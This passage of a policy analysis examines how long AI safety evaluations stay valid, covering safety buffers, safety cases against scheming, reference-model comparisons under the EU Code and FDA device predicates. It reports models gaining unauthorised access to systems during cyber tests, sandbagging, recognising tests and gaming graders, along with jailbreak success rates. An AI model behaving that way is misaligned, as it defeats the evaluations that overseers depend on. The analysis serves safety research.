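When version 3.0 replaced this policy, Anthropic's published account left out some of the changes, according to *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which compares successive versions of developers' frameworks commitment by commitment. For example, the account did not mention that Anthropic had dropped a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Zhu also found that when developers revised their triggers and thresholds, they repeatedly removed numerical figures. A figure such as 4x may be hard to measure, but an outsider can at least ask whether a model has reached it.

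### Alert thresholds and the safety buffer

A developer can also set an early-warning threshold below the capability level it is worried about. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, sets "alert thresholds" below the company's main capability thresholds, which are called Critical Capability Levels. Reaching an alert threshold is meant to indicate that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. The distance between the two is the "safety buffer".

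When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company works out how close the model is to the critical level, brings in experts as needed and draws up a response plan. The plan may include changing the alert threshold if the company decides that the risk is still acceptable and the critical level is still distant. The company may also test more often or adjust its alert thresholds if progress is too fast for the buffer to remain adequate.

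DeepMind carries out a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model, except for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. A later version needs another only if it has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance, and the company believes this could materially undermine its reasons for calling the risk acceptable. To check this, staff look at the model's origin, size and general benchmark scores after a post-training run, and may run lighter versions of the danger tests. They compare the new version with the last one that had a full assessment, as Anthropic did in 2025.

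These comparisons are about the model itself, so they may not show the effect of a new tool. DeepMind partly addresses this in advance by giving the model appropriate scaffolding and computing time in the original tests, so that they also cover systems it expects people to build. If it anticipates those systems correctly, the old result still holds when a new tool appears, but comparing model versions may not reveal a wrong guess.

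The company no longer gives a size for the buffer. In the first version of its framework, published in May 2024, the buffer was at least 6x in effective compute, which Google DeepMind roughly equated with a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. The company also aimed to test at every 6x increase and after every three months of fine-tuning, so the buffer was as wide as the gap between tests. If it kept to that schedule, a model just below the alert threshold at one test would not pass the critical level before the next. The blog post *DeepMind’s “Frontier Safety Framework” is weak and unambitious* pointed out that the schedule was an aim and not a commitment.

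Stelling and colleagues gave DeepMind 10% for evaluation frequency because the company had not explained what the safety buffer was or what determined how often it tested. They scored version 3.0, but their criticism also applies to version 3.1. Unless DeepMind states the size of the buffer, outsiders can't tell whether an alert threshold is in the right place or whether the company had good reason to move it.

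A calculation with invented numbers shows what is missing. Suppose that a test has a danger threshold of 70 points and that the current model scores 50. Scores have been rising by 4 points a month, and the measurement error is 6 points, so the model's true level could be as high as 56. The evaluation then lasts for

(threshold − current score − measurement error) / monthly growth = (70 − 50 − 6) / 4 = 3.5 months

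If growth doubles to 8 points a month, the evaluation lasts only 1.75 months.

A developer can use the same numbers to set the alert threshold. If it tests every three months, it needs a buffer of 12 points for growth and 6 for error, so the alert should be at 52, just above the model's score of 50. If it tests every six months, it needs a buffer of 30 points, so the alert should be at 40, which the model has already passed. An alert threshold is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer also states how often it tests and how fast it expects scores to rise.

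The weakest part of this calculation is the assumption that ability grows steadily. Developers release models one at a time, and ability can jump with a new model, a new tool or a larger computing budget. In the example, a single improvement of 14 points uses up the whole buffer in a day. Developers can't use the growth rate from the last few releases to predict when such a jump will come or how big it will be.

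Points on a test also don't all represent the same amount of ability. Once a model solves most of the questions, its score can level off while its ability keeps rising, and the calculation then overestimates how much time the developer has. Changing the test can also change the score. When Anthropic updated its virology test, the scores of two unchanged models moved in opposite directions.

Measurement error is also asymmetrical, because poor elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is. If better prompts would have raised the score in the example from 50 to 58, the evaluation holds for (70 − 58 − 6) / 4 = 1.5 months.

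The growth rate also depends on which model the developer is measuring. A model already on the market gains ability only from better prompts, tools and scaffolding, which might add 1 point a month, so its evaluation would last 14 months. For the next model in the series, which the company is training to be better, 3.5 months might be too long. A developer that uses one growth rate for both will test the old model too often or the new one too late.

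For these reasons, the result is best treated as the latest date for a new test. A developer would still need certain events to trigger earlier tests, to account for the jumps.

### The review of DeepMind's safety case

In 2025, DeepMind published a time-limited *safety case* for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. DeepMind used tests of the model's abilities to argue that it lacked those it would need to cause severe harm by "scheming", which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. DeepMind expected the argument to cover the model's "immediate successors" for four months.

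Barrett and colleagues, six reviewers from outside DeepMind, each spent about a day a week on the case for three months. They used Assurance 2.0, a method from safety engineering in which an argument succeeds only if no credible doubt remains that could change its conclusion. Each reviewer first read the case alone and noted doubts, so that the group would not settle on one view too early. They then checked the logic, built their own model of the system and how it could cause harm, weighed the evidence, and wrote three counter-arguments. To offset the developer's bias towards its own case, they set out to show that the system was unsafe. DeepMind clarified the main claim at the start and could comment on a draft, but was otherwise little involved.

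Many of the reviewers' findings concern the first two steps of the check. The main claim in DeepMind's diagram of the argument was that an "AI model" in a given deployment was incapable of severe harm, whether or not its aims matched its developers' intentions, but the text covered only harm through scheming by a model in internal use. The case did not define severe harm, so the reviewers had to choose their own definition: more than $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They could not tell whether "AI model" meant the model alone or also its tools, memory and scaffolding, or whether "internal" meant DeepMind or the whole of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees. The published case therefore did not make clear whether it would still apply if a model moved from a research team to the staff who run Google Search.

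The reviewers also found that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model did not reliably show the relevant abilities on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked those abilities in real use.

They objected that DeepMind had not tied its four-month time limit to any measurable criterion. This particularly concerned them because the case for the model's safety depended on it lacking certain abilities, and some of these, or the skills behind them, make an assistant more useful, such as planning, awareness of its own situation and an understanding of what other people think. During the four months, DeepMind would therefore be working to develop abilities that the case assumed the model lacked.

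They recommend that a developer state how long a safety case is meant to hold and justify that period. It should also specify:

- events that require a new assessment, such as a model update, a jump in capability, a wider deployment or new information about threats;
- how it will monitor the system for signs that the case no longer holds;
- measurable limits on the case, in terms of model version, setting and capability thresholds.

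A developer that is actively improving abilities on which the case depends should also explain why it expects the case to survive.

This recommendation seems right, though the reviewers leave the length of the period to the developer. The buffer calculation is one way to test the developer's figure. With the invented numbers above, the evaluation lasts only 3.5 months, so a claim of four months would fail. To justify four months, the developer would have to show that scores were rising by no more than 3.5 points a month.

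Some of the review's criticisms of DeepMind may be too harsh. The reviewers judged the case by the standards for a release decision, but they could not establish whether DeepMind had used it for one or had published it as research. They also could not see any internal documents that might have filled the gaps, and they regard the shortcomings as typical of the field.

The review's timing is a problem. It took three months, and the paper is dated 27 April 2026, long after a four-month period starting in 2025 had ended. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that developers would want a faster cycle but leave open whether one is possible. At this pace, outside reviewers who begin when a case is published would have about a month left for their findings to affect its use.

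### Evidence with an expiry date

Srivastava and Sah, whose decay formula appeared earlier, want to build the time limit into the evidence itself, and list "temporal validity" among six properties that good evidence must have. They describe two imaginary hospitals that use the same diagnostic model and both report 94% accuracy. One introduced the model through a randomised rollout, logs cases where doctors overrule it and monitors whether its confidence drifts away from its accuracy. The other has only the accuracy figure. The first hospital could notice that its evidence was going out of date, while the second would have little to check its figure against.

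In *R-BED*, Srivastava turns the idea into a procedure. The developer keeps an "Evidence Validity Register" with an entry for every piece of evidence on which a claim or an authorisation depends. Each entry records:

- the claim and the test behind it;
- the exact configuration tested, including the model, prompts, tools, permissions, data and safeguards;
- the date, the owner and the uncertainty of the result;
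- a date for review and, optionally, a hard expiry date;
- the changes that would invalidate the evidence, which are compulsory for claims about serious harm.

The developer also declares how strongly the evidence depends on each component. When a component changes, a table gives the default consequence:

| How much the evidence depends on the component | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
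| Critically | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| To a relevant degree | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Only slightly | No effect | No effect | Review |

In the terms used above, "no effect" means keep, "retest" means repeat, and "invalid" means discard. "Review" means that a person checks whether the evidence still holds, which can lead to any of these three outcomes.

Srivastava illustrates the table with an invented customer-service agent that issues refunds. A major update to the model invalidates one piece of evidence, because that evidence depended critically on the model. The claim this evidence supported becomes unresolved, and the person who authorised the system has to review the authorisation. Evidence that doesn't depend on the model remains valid.

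Other rules make the register harder to game or neglect. An authorisation can't outlast the evidence it depends on. If an entry lists no dependencies, any change bigger than a patch requires a retest, so a developer gains nothing by leaving the field blank. But a developer can still understate a dependency or call a major change minor, and the table will then give the wrong result. The register also has no rule for many small patches that add up to a large change, so Srivastava advises organisations to set their own limit on the total.

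Nobody has yet shown that any of this leads to better decisions. Srivastava states that the register is a proposal that has not been tested empirically, and that the intervals and the table are illustrative defaults. A script reproduces the figures in the refund example, but that only confirms the arithmetic. The paper ends with seven hypotheses for others to test.

The general principle of keeping safety evidence current has a better record. Barrett and colleagues note that operators in aviation, rail and nuclear energy maintain the safety case throughout a system's life. For AI, the open problem is how long an evaluation should remain valid and which changes should end that period. Developers could start to answer this by rerunning their old evaluations at regular intervals, including those to be kept according to the table, and counting how often the new result would have changed the decision.

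## Relying on tests of an earlier model

A developer can also rely on evidence from a different model. For example, a company might spend two months assessing a large model, using biologists, outside testers and a helpful-only version, and judge its risk acceptable. If the company later finishes a smaller, cheaper model, it can skip most of that work by showing that the new model is no more dangerous than the large one, which is called the reference model.

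The argument depends on several claims:

- The judgement about the reference model was sound and still holds.
- The new model is no better at anything that could contribute to the harm.
- It is no more inclined to misbehave.
- Its safeguards work at least as well.
- People will use it in similar ways, with similar tools and computing time.

The claim about the reference model can weaken even if the new model doesn't change, as happened with Anthropic's comparison of Opus 5 with Fable 5.

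Developers usually support the claim about ability with benchmark scores, but equal scores can hide a real difference. If two models each score p on n independent questions, the new one could still be better by up to about

1.645 × √(2p(1 − p) / n)

at 95% confidence. With scores of 50% on 100 questions, that is about 12 points. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a virology test of 350 questions and a test of 108 open-ended questions about faulty laboratory protocols. At scores near 50%, these could miss gains of about 6 and 11 points. Ruling out a gain of more than 2 points would take about 3,400 questions. Developers can narrow the range by giving both models the same questions, with several attempts at each.

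Total scores can also hide a new ability. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports results on 15 simulated network attacks, where a model passes if at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. GPT-5.2-Codex passed 8 and GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12, but the older model passed a scenario involving a leaked access token that the newer one failed. This may have been luck, since a single success is enough to pass. But a developer that compared only the totals would have concluded that the older model could do nothing the newer one couldn't.

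### The EU Code's version of the argument

Appendix 2 of the EU Code of Practice, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, turns this argument into a rule. It calls the earlier model a "safe reference model" and the new one a "similarly safe or safer model". The rule applies to one risk at a time, so a model might qualify as similarly safe for biological weapons risk and still need a full assessment for cyberattacks. It also compares individual model versions, not whole families.

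A reference model has to meet three requirements:

- Its developer completed the Code's full assessment and found the risks acceptable, and the AI Office has received the Model Report. Alternatively, the model was on the market before the Code's publication on 10 July 2025.
- The company making the comparison knows enough about the model's design, abilities, tendencies, access to tools and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a company's own models and for any model on which it could carry out the full assessment itself, which requires having the weights. A rival's closed model would rarely qualify.
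- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable.

The new model then has to meet three conditions:

1. The developer has looked for ways in which the model could cause the harm and foresees none that is materially different from those of the reference model.
2. On up-to-date, lightweight benchmarks of general ability and of the specific risk, all its scores are lower than or equal to the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error". The developer may disregard minor increases in ability that don't materially increase the risk.
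3. The developer knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and has no other reason to think that the risk has increased.

The developer must also allow a safety margin wide enough to account for measurement error and missing information, so a noisy test should make the comparison harder to pass. Without this requirement, a developer could use noisy tests and dismiss a real gain as within the "margin of error". The Code gives no figure for the safety margin either.

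The third condition mentions abilities, tendencies and safeguards but not tools, although the Code elsewhere lists access to new tools as a change that can undermine an assessment. A developer that gave the new model a browser would have to account for that change under the first condition or the general wording at the end of the third.

The developer of a model that meets the conditions doesn't need independent outside evaluators before release. It doesn't have to publish a summary of the Model Report or, after release, give outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. If the model meets the conditions for every identified risk, the developer can also skip the six-month update.

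The developer must still send the AI Office a Model Report justifying how both models meet the criteria. The Code doesn't expressly excuse the developer from running its own full set of tests, but it refers to "exempted and/or reduced parts" of the assessment, which suggests that a lighter assessment is expected. In his talk *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos, who founded the nonprofit SaferAI, gave the example of a company that trains Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models together. If the company demonstrates that Opus, the largest, is safe and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet and Haiku, it has very little extra to do for them.

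The exemptions seem a sensible way to save work on smaller models, but together they remove most outside scrutiny. The AI Office may be the only outsider that sees the comparison, and it has to notice if a benchmark was too easy or a difference was left out.

The alternative for models sold before the Code is less strict. When the Code came out, the chairs of its safety chapter named OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models on the EU market. All three could serve as references without a full assessment under the Code or a judgment that their risks are acceptable, as long as there are no reasonable grounds to think the risks are unacceptable. The leading models of late 2026 would score far above o3 and fail the second condition, so this route now mainly helps developers of smaller or cheaper models.

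A reference model can also lose its status, for example if researchers find a way around its safeguards. The developer of the newer model then has six months to find another reference or complete everything it had skipped, and can keep the model on the market in the meantime. Six months is a long time for companies that release several models a year, although the Code's general duties on unacceptable risks and on incidents involving similar models may require action sooner.

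### How far a chain of comparisons can drift

Suppose a developer fully assesses model A, shows that model B is similarly safe, and then wants to use B as the reference for model C, and C for model D. The Code doesn't explicitly forbid this, but its wording mostly rules it out. A reference model released after the Code must have "completed the full" assessment. If the developer relied on exemptions for B, it skipped parts of that assessment, which the six-month rule describes as still to be completed.

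A developer could argue that B did complete the assessment, because the exemptions are part of the rules, and that the AI Office has B's report. This reading is possible but weak, because signatories must interpret the Code in light of its purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risks, which a chain of light comparisons would defeat. The alternative for older models can't extend a chain either, since its cut-off date is fixed.

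Small increases from one model to the next can add up unnoticed, as they can with Anthropic's measure of Effective Compute. In an invented example, model A scores 50 on a test of dangerous ability, and the rule allows each new model to score up to 2 points above a reference model. If the reference is always the previous release, the sixth release after model A can score 62. If the reference is always model A, no release can score above 52.

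A developer whose model exceeded that limit would do a full assessment and, if the risk was acceptable, could use the model as the new reference. The table shows what happens if every release gains 2 points.

| Release | Score | Compared with the previous release | Compared with the last fully assessed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | Passes (limit 52) | Passes (limit 52) |
| 2 | 54 | Passes (limit 54) | Fails (limit 52), full assessment |
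| 3 | 56 | Passes (limit 56) | Passes (limit 56) |
| 4 | 58 | Passes (limit 58) | Fails (limit 56), full assessment |
| 5 | 60 | Passes (limit 60) | Passes (limit 60) |
| 6 | 62 | Passes (limit 62) | Fails (limit 60), full assessment |

Both developers end up with a model that scores 62. One has not looked closely at any model after model A, while the other has carried out three full assessments and could have stopped after any of them. Scores can climb steadily like this because developers try to make each release better than the last. Random measurement error would not cause such a climb, because it goes in both directions.

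Before testing GPT-5.5 on biochemistry, OpenAI decided that a 30% jump from the previous model's score would warrant further investigation. GPT-5.4 Thinking had scored 30.97% and GPT-5.5 scored 32.32%, a difference of 1.35 points, which OpenAI called well within the threshold. The threshold seems to be 30 percentage points. If so, two successive releases could raise the score from 31% to almost 91% without an investigation.

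That would be a serious weakness if OpenAI relied on this test alone. But the test measures general knowledge that correlates with biological risk, and OpenAI also compares its models with fixed reference points, such as human experts' scores. It already treats GPT-5.5 as High in biology and applies the safeguards for that level.

An evaluator can also state in advance how much further improvement its conclusions cover. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that METR thought GPT-5 was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, to sabotage AI development, or to copy itself and survive outside its developer's control. METR expected these conclusions to remain true after further improvement, as long as it was no greater than the improvement from o3 to GPT-5.

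METR measures that improvement partly by "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon was 1 hour 30 minutes for o3 and 2 hours 15 minutes for GPT-5, so another gain of the same proportion would take it to about 3 hours 20 minutes. The limit is hard to apply precisely, because the uncertainty range for GPT-5 alone ran from 65 minutes to four and a half hours. But because the limit is tied to one assessed model, a series of small releases could not extend it.

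Another reason METR included a margin was that by the time it got access to GPT-5, OpenAI could already have been using the model internally, and someone could have stolen it. If METR had found a serious risk then, the best time to act would have passed. A conclusion that also covers the next model gives the developer some protection while that model is still in training.

### GPT-5.4 Pro and its missing system card

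On 5 March 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro, a slower and much more expensive option for difficult tasks. It offered Pro through its API (the interface for software developers) and to customers on its Pro and Enterprise plans, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.4 doubles down on safety as competition heats up*. The system card OpenAI published that day covered only Thinking.

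Mahajan and a co-author (2026), in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, argued that OpenAI had released the strongest model available ("SOTA" means state of the art) without any public safety evaluation. They noticed the problem by accident. While testing another company's model, they spent $6,000 running the biology benchmark LAB-Bench on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking, and Pro did much better. On questions about scientific figures, it scored 78.3% without tools, comparable to Claude Opus 4.6 with tools. They wanted to check this against OpenAI's own safety results, but GPT-5.2 Pro had no system card.

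For GPT-5.4 Pro, they relied on the general benchmark scores OpenAI had published. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 83.3% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, against 77.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 68.8% for Opus 4.6. It also led on web research, and on a very hard set of academic questions when the models could use tools. Without tools, Gemini was slightly ahead on those questions. Gemini and GPT-5.4 Pro were practically tied on graduate-level science.

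The critics inferred from these results that Pro was probably also the best model at virology questions and at orchestrating cyberattacks. This was plausible, but none of the published tests measured either ability. The critics thought it highly unlikely that Pro posed a catastrophic risk, largely because OpenAI's other protections, such as its classifiers, would still apply. They complained instead that the missing results gave outside researchers a false picture of what frontier models could do.

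The critics later added a prominent correction to their post. They wrote that OpenAI's Pro versions had lacked their own system cards since at least o3-pro, that other people had already pointed this out, and that Pro was "probably just fancy scaffolding" on top of the Thinking model. They acknowledged that they should have looked harder into what Pro was. The correction undercuts the post's title, because OpenAI had tested the underlying model. The critics stood by their recommendations, including a small independent team to run existing safety tests on major new models as soon as they are released. In their view, the strongest system that people can buy is what matters, and OpenAI charged far more for Pro and listed it as a separate model.

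A commenter on the post explained the case for OpenAI's approach. Pro appears to use the same weights as Thinking, generate several lines of reasoning and select the best. If the tests show that the Thinking model is safe even when an attacker builds scaffolding around it, they also cover OpenAI's own scaffolding. OpenAI used similar reasoning in August 2025, when it called its safety results for GPT-5's thinking model "strong proxies" for the Pro setting and did not rerun those evaluations.

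Thinking is about as close a reference model for Pro as one could hope for. The main remaining difference is computing time, so the argument for relying on Thinking's tests depends on whether they used enough of it. Some of the hacking tests probably did. On one set of challenges, OpenAI counted a challenge as solved if any of 12 attempts worked. A model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt has about a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in 12. Pro also explores several attempts, but it has to choose between them without knowing which is right, so such a test may even overstate what it can do.

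The case is weaker for biology, because the card describes no comparable allowance for multiple attempts on its biology questions. Pro also offered longer runs and different scaffolding, and the card warns that either could exceed its results, all of which it calls a lower bound.

OpenAI's next card, from April 2026, gave some idea of how much difference the Pro setting makes. OpenAI still generally treated GPT-5.5's results as strong proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro, but tested Pro separately where it thought the setting could materially affect the risk or the safeguards needed. On the biochemistry test, Pro scored 39.26%, about 7 points above the base model, a gap five times the gain from GPT-5.4 Thinking to GPT-5.5. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge, the base model stayed below the experts' 80% when refusals didn't count as successes, while Pro reached 81.67%.

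Neither result changed the release decision, because OpenAI already treated the base model as High in biology. OpenAI also treated GPT-5.4 Thinking as High in both biology and cybersecurity, so separate tests of GPT-5.4 Pro would probably have left its safeguards unchanged unless they had found signs of Critical ability.

Tests of a base model are least reliable as a proxy for a more expensive product when the base model is just below a threshold, and OpenAI has sometimes taken this into account. GPT-5's thinking model was close to the High threshold in biology, so the company also ran its biological evaluations on the Pro setting, according to a passage that Mahajan and a co-author quote. To rule out Critical cyber ability in GPT-5.5, it used setups with large amounts of computing time. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Update* describes running all capability tests at maximum reasoning effort to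 get an upper bound. Those results are a better basis for judging a more expensive product, although users who build their own scaffolding might still exceed the bound.

The 7-point gap on biochemistry would be hard to call negligible under the EU Code. A developer would have to argue that the increase doesn't materially affect the risk, or assess Pro in full. OpenAI may have covered its Pro versions in its confidential reports to the AI Office.

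In an older case, the tested model differed more from the released one. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, Mowshowitz complained that most of the tests in OpenAI's o1 system card were not run on the released o1, and that the reported abilities were implausibly low. The argument from shared weights does not apply if the developer tested different weights.

### Medical devices cleared by comparison

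American regulators have approved some medical devices by comparing them with earlier ones since 1976, so researchers can study what happened to those devices afterwards. Under the 510(k) route, a manufacturer shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called the *predicate*. Becker's Hospital Review's *2 studies note potential flaws in FDA device approvals* quotes the FDA as saying the new device must be "as safe and effective" as the predicate. The riskiest devices generally need premarket approval instead, which normally requires clinical trials.

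Nearly all devices in the US take the 510(k) route. Once the FDA has cleared a device, later manufacturers can use it as a predicate to compare their own devices with, so chains of comparisons are normal. Devices already on sale when the law changed in 1976 can be predicates too, much like AI models sold before the EU Code. In 2018 the FDA said that nearly 20% of clearances relied on a predicate more than ten years old.

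Manufacturers can even use a predicate that has had a Class I recall, the most serious kind, which indicates a high probability of serious harm or death. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia et al., 2023) identified 156 devices cleared under 510(k) that had Class I recalls between 2017 and 2021. Of the 127 whose predicates could be traced, 56 (44%) had relied on a predicate with its own Class I recall.

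The 44% is a share of recalled devices. Becker's wrongly reported it as a share of all devices cleared by this route, which would be far more alarming.

The researchers also found that 104 of the 156 devices had served as predicates for a total of 265 later devices, and that 50 of the 104 had at least one descendant with a Class I recall. Compared with matched controls, devices whose predicates had a Class I recall were 6.4 times as likely to have one themselves (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4).

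These figures do not prove that the choice of predicate caused the later recalls. Some kinds of device are harder to make safely than others, and matching may not fully correct for this. Related devices may also share a faulty part, and a recall may lead regulators and manufacturers to examine similar products more closely. Under any of these explanations, a serious problem with a reference product is a reason to examine the products that depend on it.

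A second, larger study, by Everhart and colleagues, had a similar result. It examined 35,176 devices cleared between 2003 and 2018, according to FDAnews' *Reforms Needed in FDA's 510(k) Process, Studies Say*. A research brief from the University of Minnesota reports that devices with three or more predicates under an ongoing recall were about 81% more likely to be recalled than devices with none.

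Devices that cited newer predicates were also more likely to be recalled, possibly because the faults of a device that has been on the market for many years have had time to show, while those of a recently cleared one have not. If so, an older reference may be better than a newer one, provided that someone has monitored how it performed. The same could apply to an AI model that people have used widely for a year, although its record would be little help in judging abilities that only the newer model has.

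The EU Code is stricter than the 510(k) rules when a reference turns out to be unsafe. A model cannot be a reference if there are reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable, and the developers of models that relied on it must respond within six months. US manufacturers did not have to tell the FDA that a predicate was under an ongoing recall, according to the University of Minnesota's brief. The researchers suggest requiring more information in applications. Joseph Ross, a Yale professor quoted in Medical Xpress' *Loophole enables FDA approval of unsafe medical devices, study finds* (2023), said closing the loophole for recalled predicates would take an act of Congress.

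## Running new tests before release

When the old results no longer hold and no earlier model is close enough to stand in, the developer has to test again, and it first has to decide what it wants to find out. In *Building strong safety evaluations*, a November 2026 guide, Anthropic admits that when it calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model scored better on a set of tests someone built. Anthropic uses "safety evaluation" for tests of what a model does with a request, such as a user's question about the right dose of a drug, and not for tests of what the model is able to do. A release decision needs both kinds. If a model could design a weapon but always declines, its risk depends on its safeguards, unlike the risk of a model that couldn't design one.

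### Light or full testing

The EU Code, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, calls for a full assessment process before release and "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated question sets, throughout a model's life. Signatories run the lighter tests at trigger points they define in advance, which can be a date, an amount of training compute, a stage of development, or a change in who has access, how much computing time the model gets or which tools it can use. These tests don't have to meet the Code's standards for rigour, staffing and outside evaluators. If the results are worrying, the developer widens the assessment or runs the full process.

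A light test is useful only if it can detect a change. If the last model already scored 95% on a question set, a more capable model can't score much higher, so a developer that relies on that set will keep concluding that a full test is unnecessary.

### Fixing the version and matching real use

The developer then picks one version and records its exact configuration, including the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation). Testing takes weeks and training continues in the meantime, so outside testers often get a different version from the one released. METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, and the UK AI Security Institute tested an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

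For full tests, the Code sets two minimum standards for elicitation, which means drawing out the model's abilities. Testers must be at least as good at this as the people who might misuse the model. They must also test the model the way people will use it, including any tools and scaffolding the developer plans to add. If customers have already built similar models into other products, testers must cover those setups too, unless the developer can rule out the same use of its own model.

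Testers also have to read the transcripts, because a software bug or a stray refusal looks the same as inability in the final score. The Code requires developers to pay for enough engineering support to find such cases. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic said one test of the model's skill at sabotage had done too little to draw out its abilities, which undermined the company's confidence in the result. Mowshowitz would simply assume that future models have the ability.

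Security concerns have made it harder for tests to match real use. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were running without their cyber safeguards, and a mistake in an outside company's test environment had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes a case in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and then found that it had taken unauthorised actions online.

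Anthropic has since hardened its test environments and temporarily stopped running many of the evaluations that give models internet access, as Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. It now uses real-time monitoring for the web-search tests that still need a connection. These precautions seem right, but customers will use the model online, so a clean result from a sealed environment supports a weaker claim than one from the setting they will use it in. The developer should record this difference as a validity condition.

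### Testing with and without safeguards

Testing a model without safeguards estimates what an attacker could do after stealing the weights or getting past the refusals, while testing it with safeguards estimates what an attacker could do through the ordinary product. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) explains what each combination of results implies.

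| Without safeguards | With safeguards | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous abilities | Refuses dangerous requests | Probably release it, even with open weights |
| No dangerous abilities | Often complies | Perhaps release it, but strengthen the safeguards before a more capable model arrives |
| Dangerous abilities | Refuses | Perhaps offer it through an API with restrictions, and protect the weights from theft |
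| Dangerous abilities | Often complies | Hold back any release until the safeguards are stronger |

A developer with only one of the two results can't tell which row it is in. This was the usual situation in early 2025. Bowen and colleagues found that Google had reported dangerous-capability tests of Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards, while Anthropic had reported them for Claude 3 and 3.5 only on a "low-refusal" version. OpenAI had reported both for o1. Outside evaluators mostly had to test models with the safeguards in place. Their access has improved since then, as the incident at the UK institute shows.

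Tests of safeguards have to include determined attackers. Cisco, which sells security products, compared single-message attacks with longer conversations on 15 flagship models from five companies. Single-message attacks succeeded between 2% and 65% of the time, depending on the model, and longer conversations between 8% and 88%. The two methods ranked the models differently, so a developer can't estimate the success rate of longer attacks by adding a margin to the single-message score.

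Anthropic recommends that one AI model play the user and respond to whatever the tested model says. In its example, a user presents a romance scam as an effort to find a recently widowed relative a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless, but together they show an intent to target vulnerable people. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point, according to Business Standard. Anthropic also wants developers to count refusals of harmless requests, because otherwise a model could get a perfect score by refusing everything, including a plea for help from someone in crisis.

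### What a clean result is worth

Suppose testers make 60 attempts to get dangerous help from a model and all of them fail. Srivastava's formula for clean trials gives the highest success rate p that they can't rule out with 95% confidence. For small p it simplifies, because the chance of n failures in a row is close to e^(−np), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so

upper bound ≈ 3 / n

With 60 attempts, the bound is about 5% (the exact formula gives 4.9%).

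An attacker with a 5% chance of success per attempt has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. At 0.1% per attempt, the chance is still about 10%. The bound also doesn't measure how bad a success would be. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that 79% of benchmarks reduce safety to a pass or fail rate, treat that rate as a calibrated probability and ignore severity.

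Even the 5% figure is too optimistic if the test was weaker than real use. The table shows the effect of some invented corrections on the result from the same 60 clean attempts.

| Assumption | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| The test drew out the model's full ability, and the graders missed nothing | 5% |
| A skilled attacker would succeed three times as often as the testers | 15% |
| The model recognised 24 of the 60 attempts as tests and held back | 8% |
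| The grader misses one success in five | 6% |
| The last three together | About 30% |

The developer doesn't know the real corrections. If an attacker uses a tool the testers never tried, the attacker's advantage could be far more than threefold, and the 60 attempts would provide very little evidence about it.

Test recognition is particularly hard to correct for because testers mostly learn of it when a model mentions it. In its 2026 risk report, as described in Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic concedes that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. It also warns of "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately underperforms, perhaps to improve its chances of release or reduce the monitoring it faces.

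For Opus 4.6, Anthropic had an AI grader check 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests for sandbagging and refusals. The company thought a model was unlikely to sandbag without mentioning it in its visible reasoning. Mowshowitz expects that assumption to fail just when a model becomes dangerous enough for it to matter. Checking more transcripts of the same kind would not easily answer his objection. Anthropic's newer tests start from real internal transcripts and run on realistic infrastructure, which should at least make them harder for a model to recognise as tests.

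A model that recognises a test doesn't always look safer in it, though. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that do a lot of "metagaming" (roughly, reasoning about the test itself) respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better in the tests also tended to do better in real use. This supports using such tests to rank models, which is a more modest purpose than estimating how often they misbehave.

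Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is, if it finds the answer key to a hacking test, or safer than it is, if it learns what a safety grader rewards. The testing company Gray Swan measured how often models exploited gaps in an evaluation instead of doing the task. The rates ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. Testers would have to read most of the transcripts from a model at the upper end before they could trust its score.

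### Replacing a worn-out test

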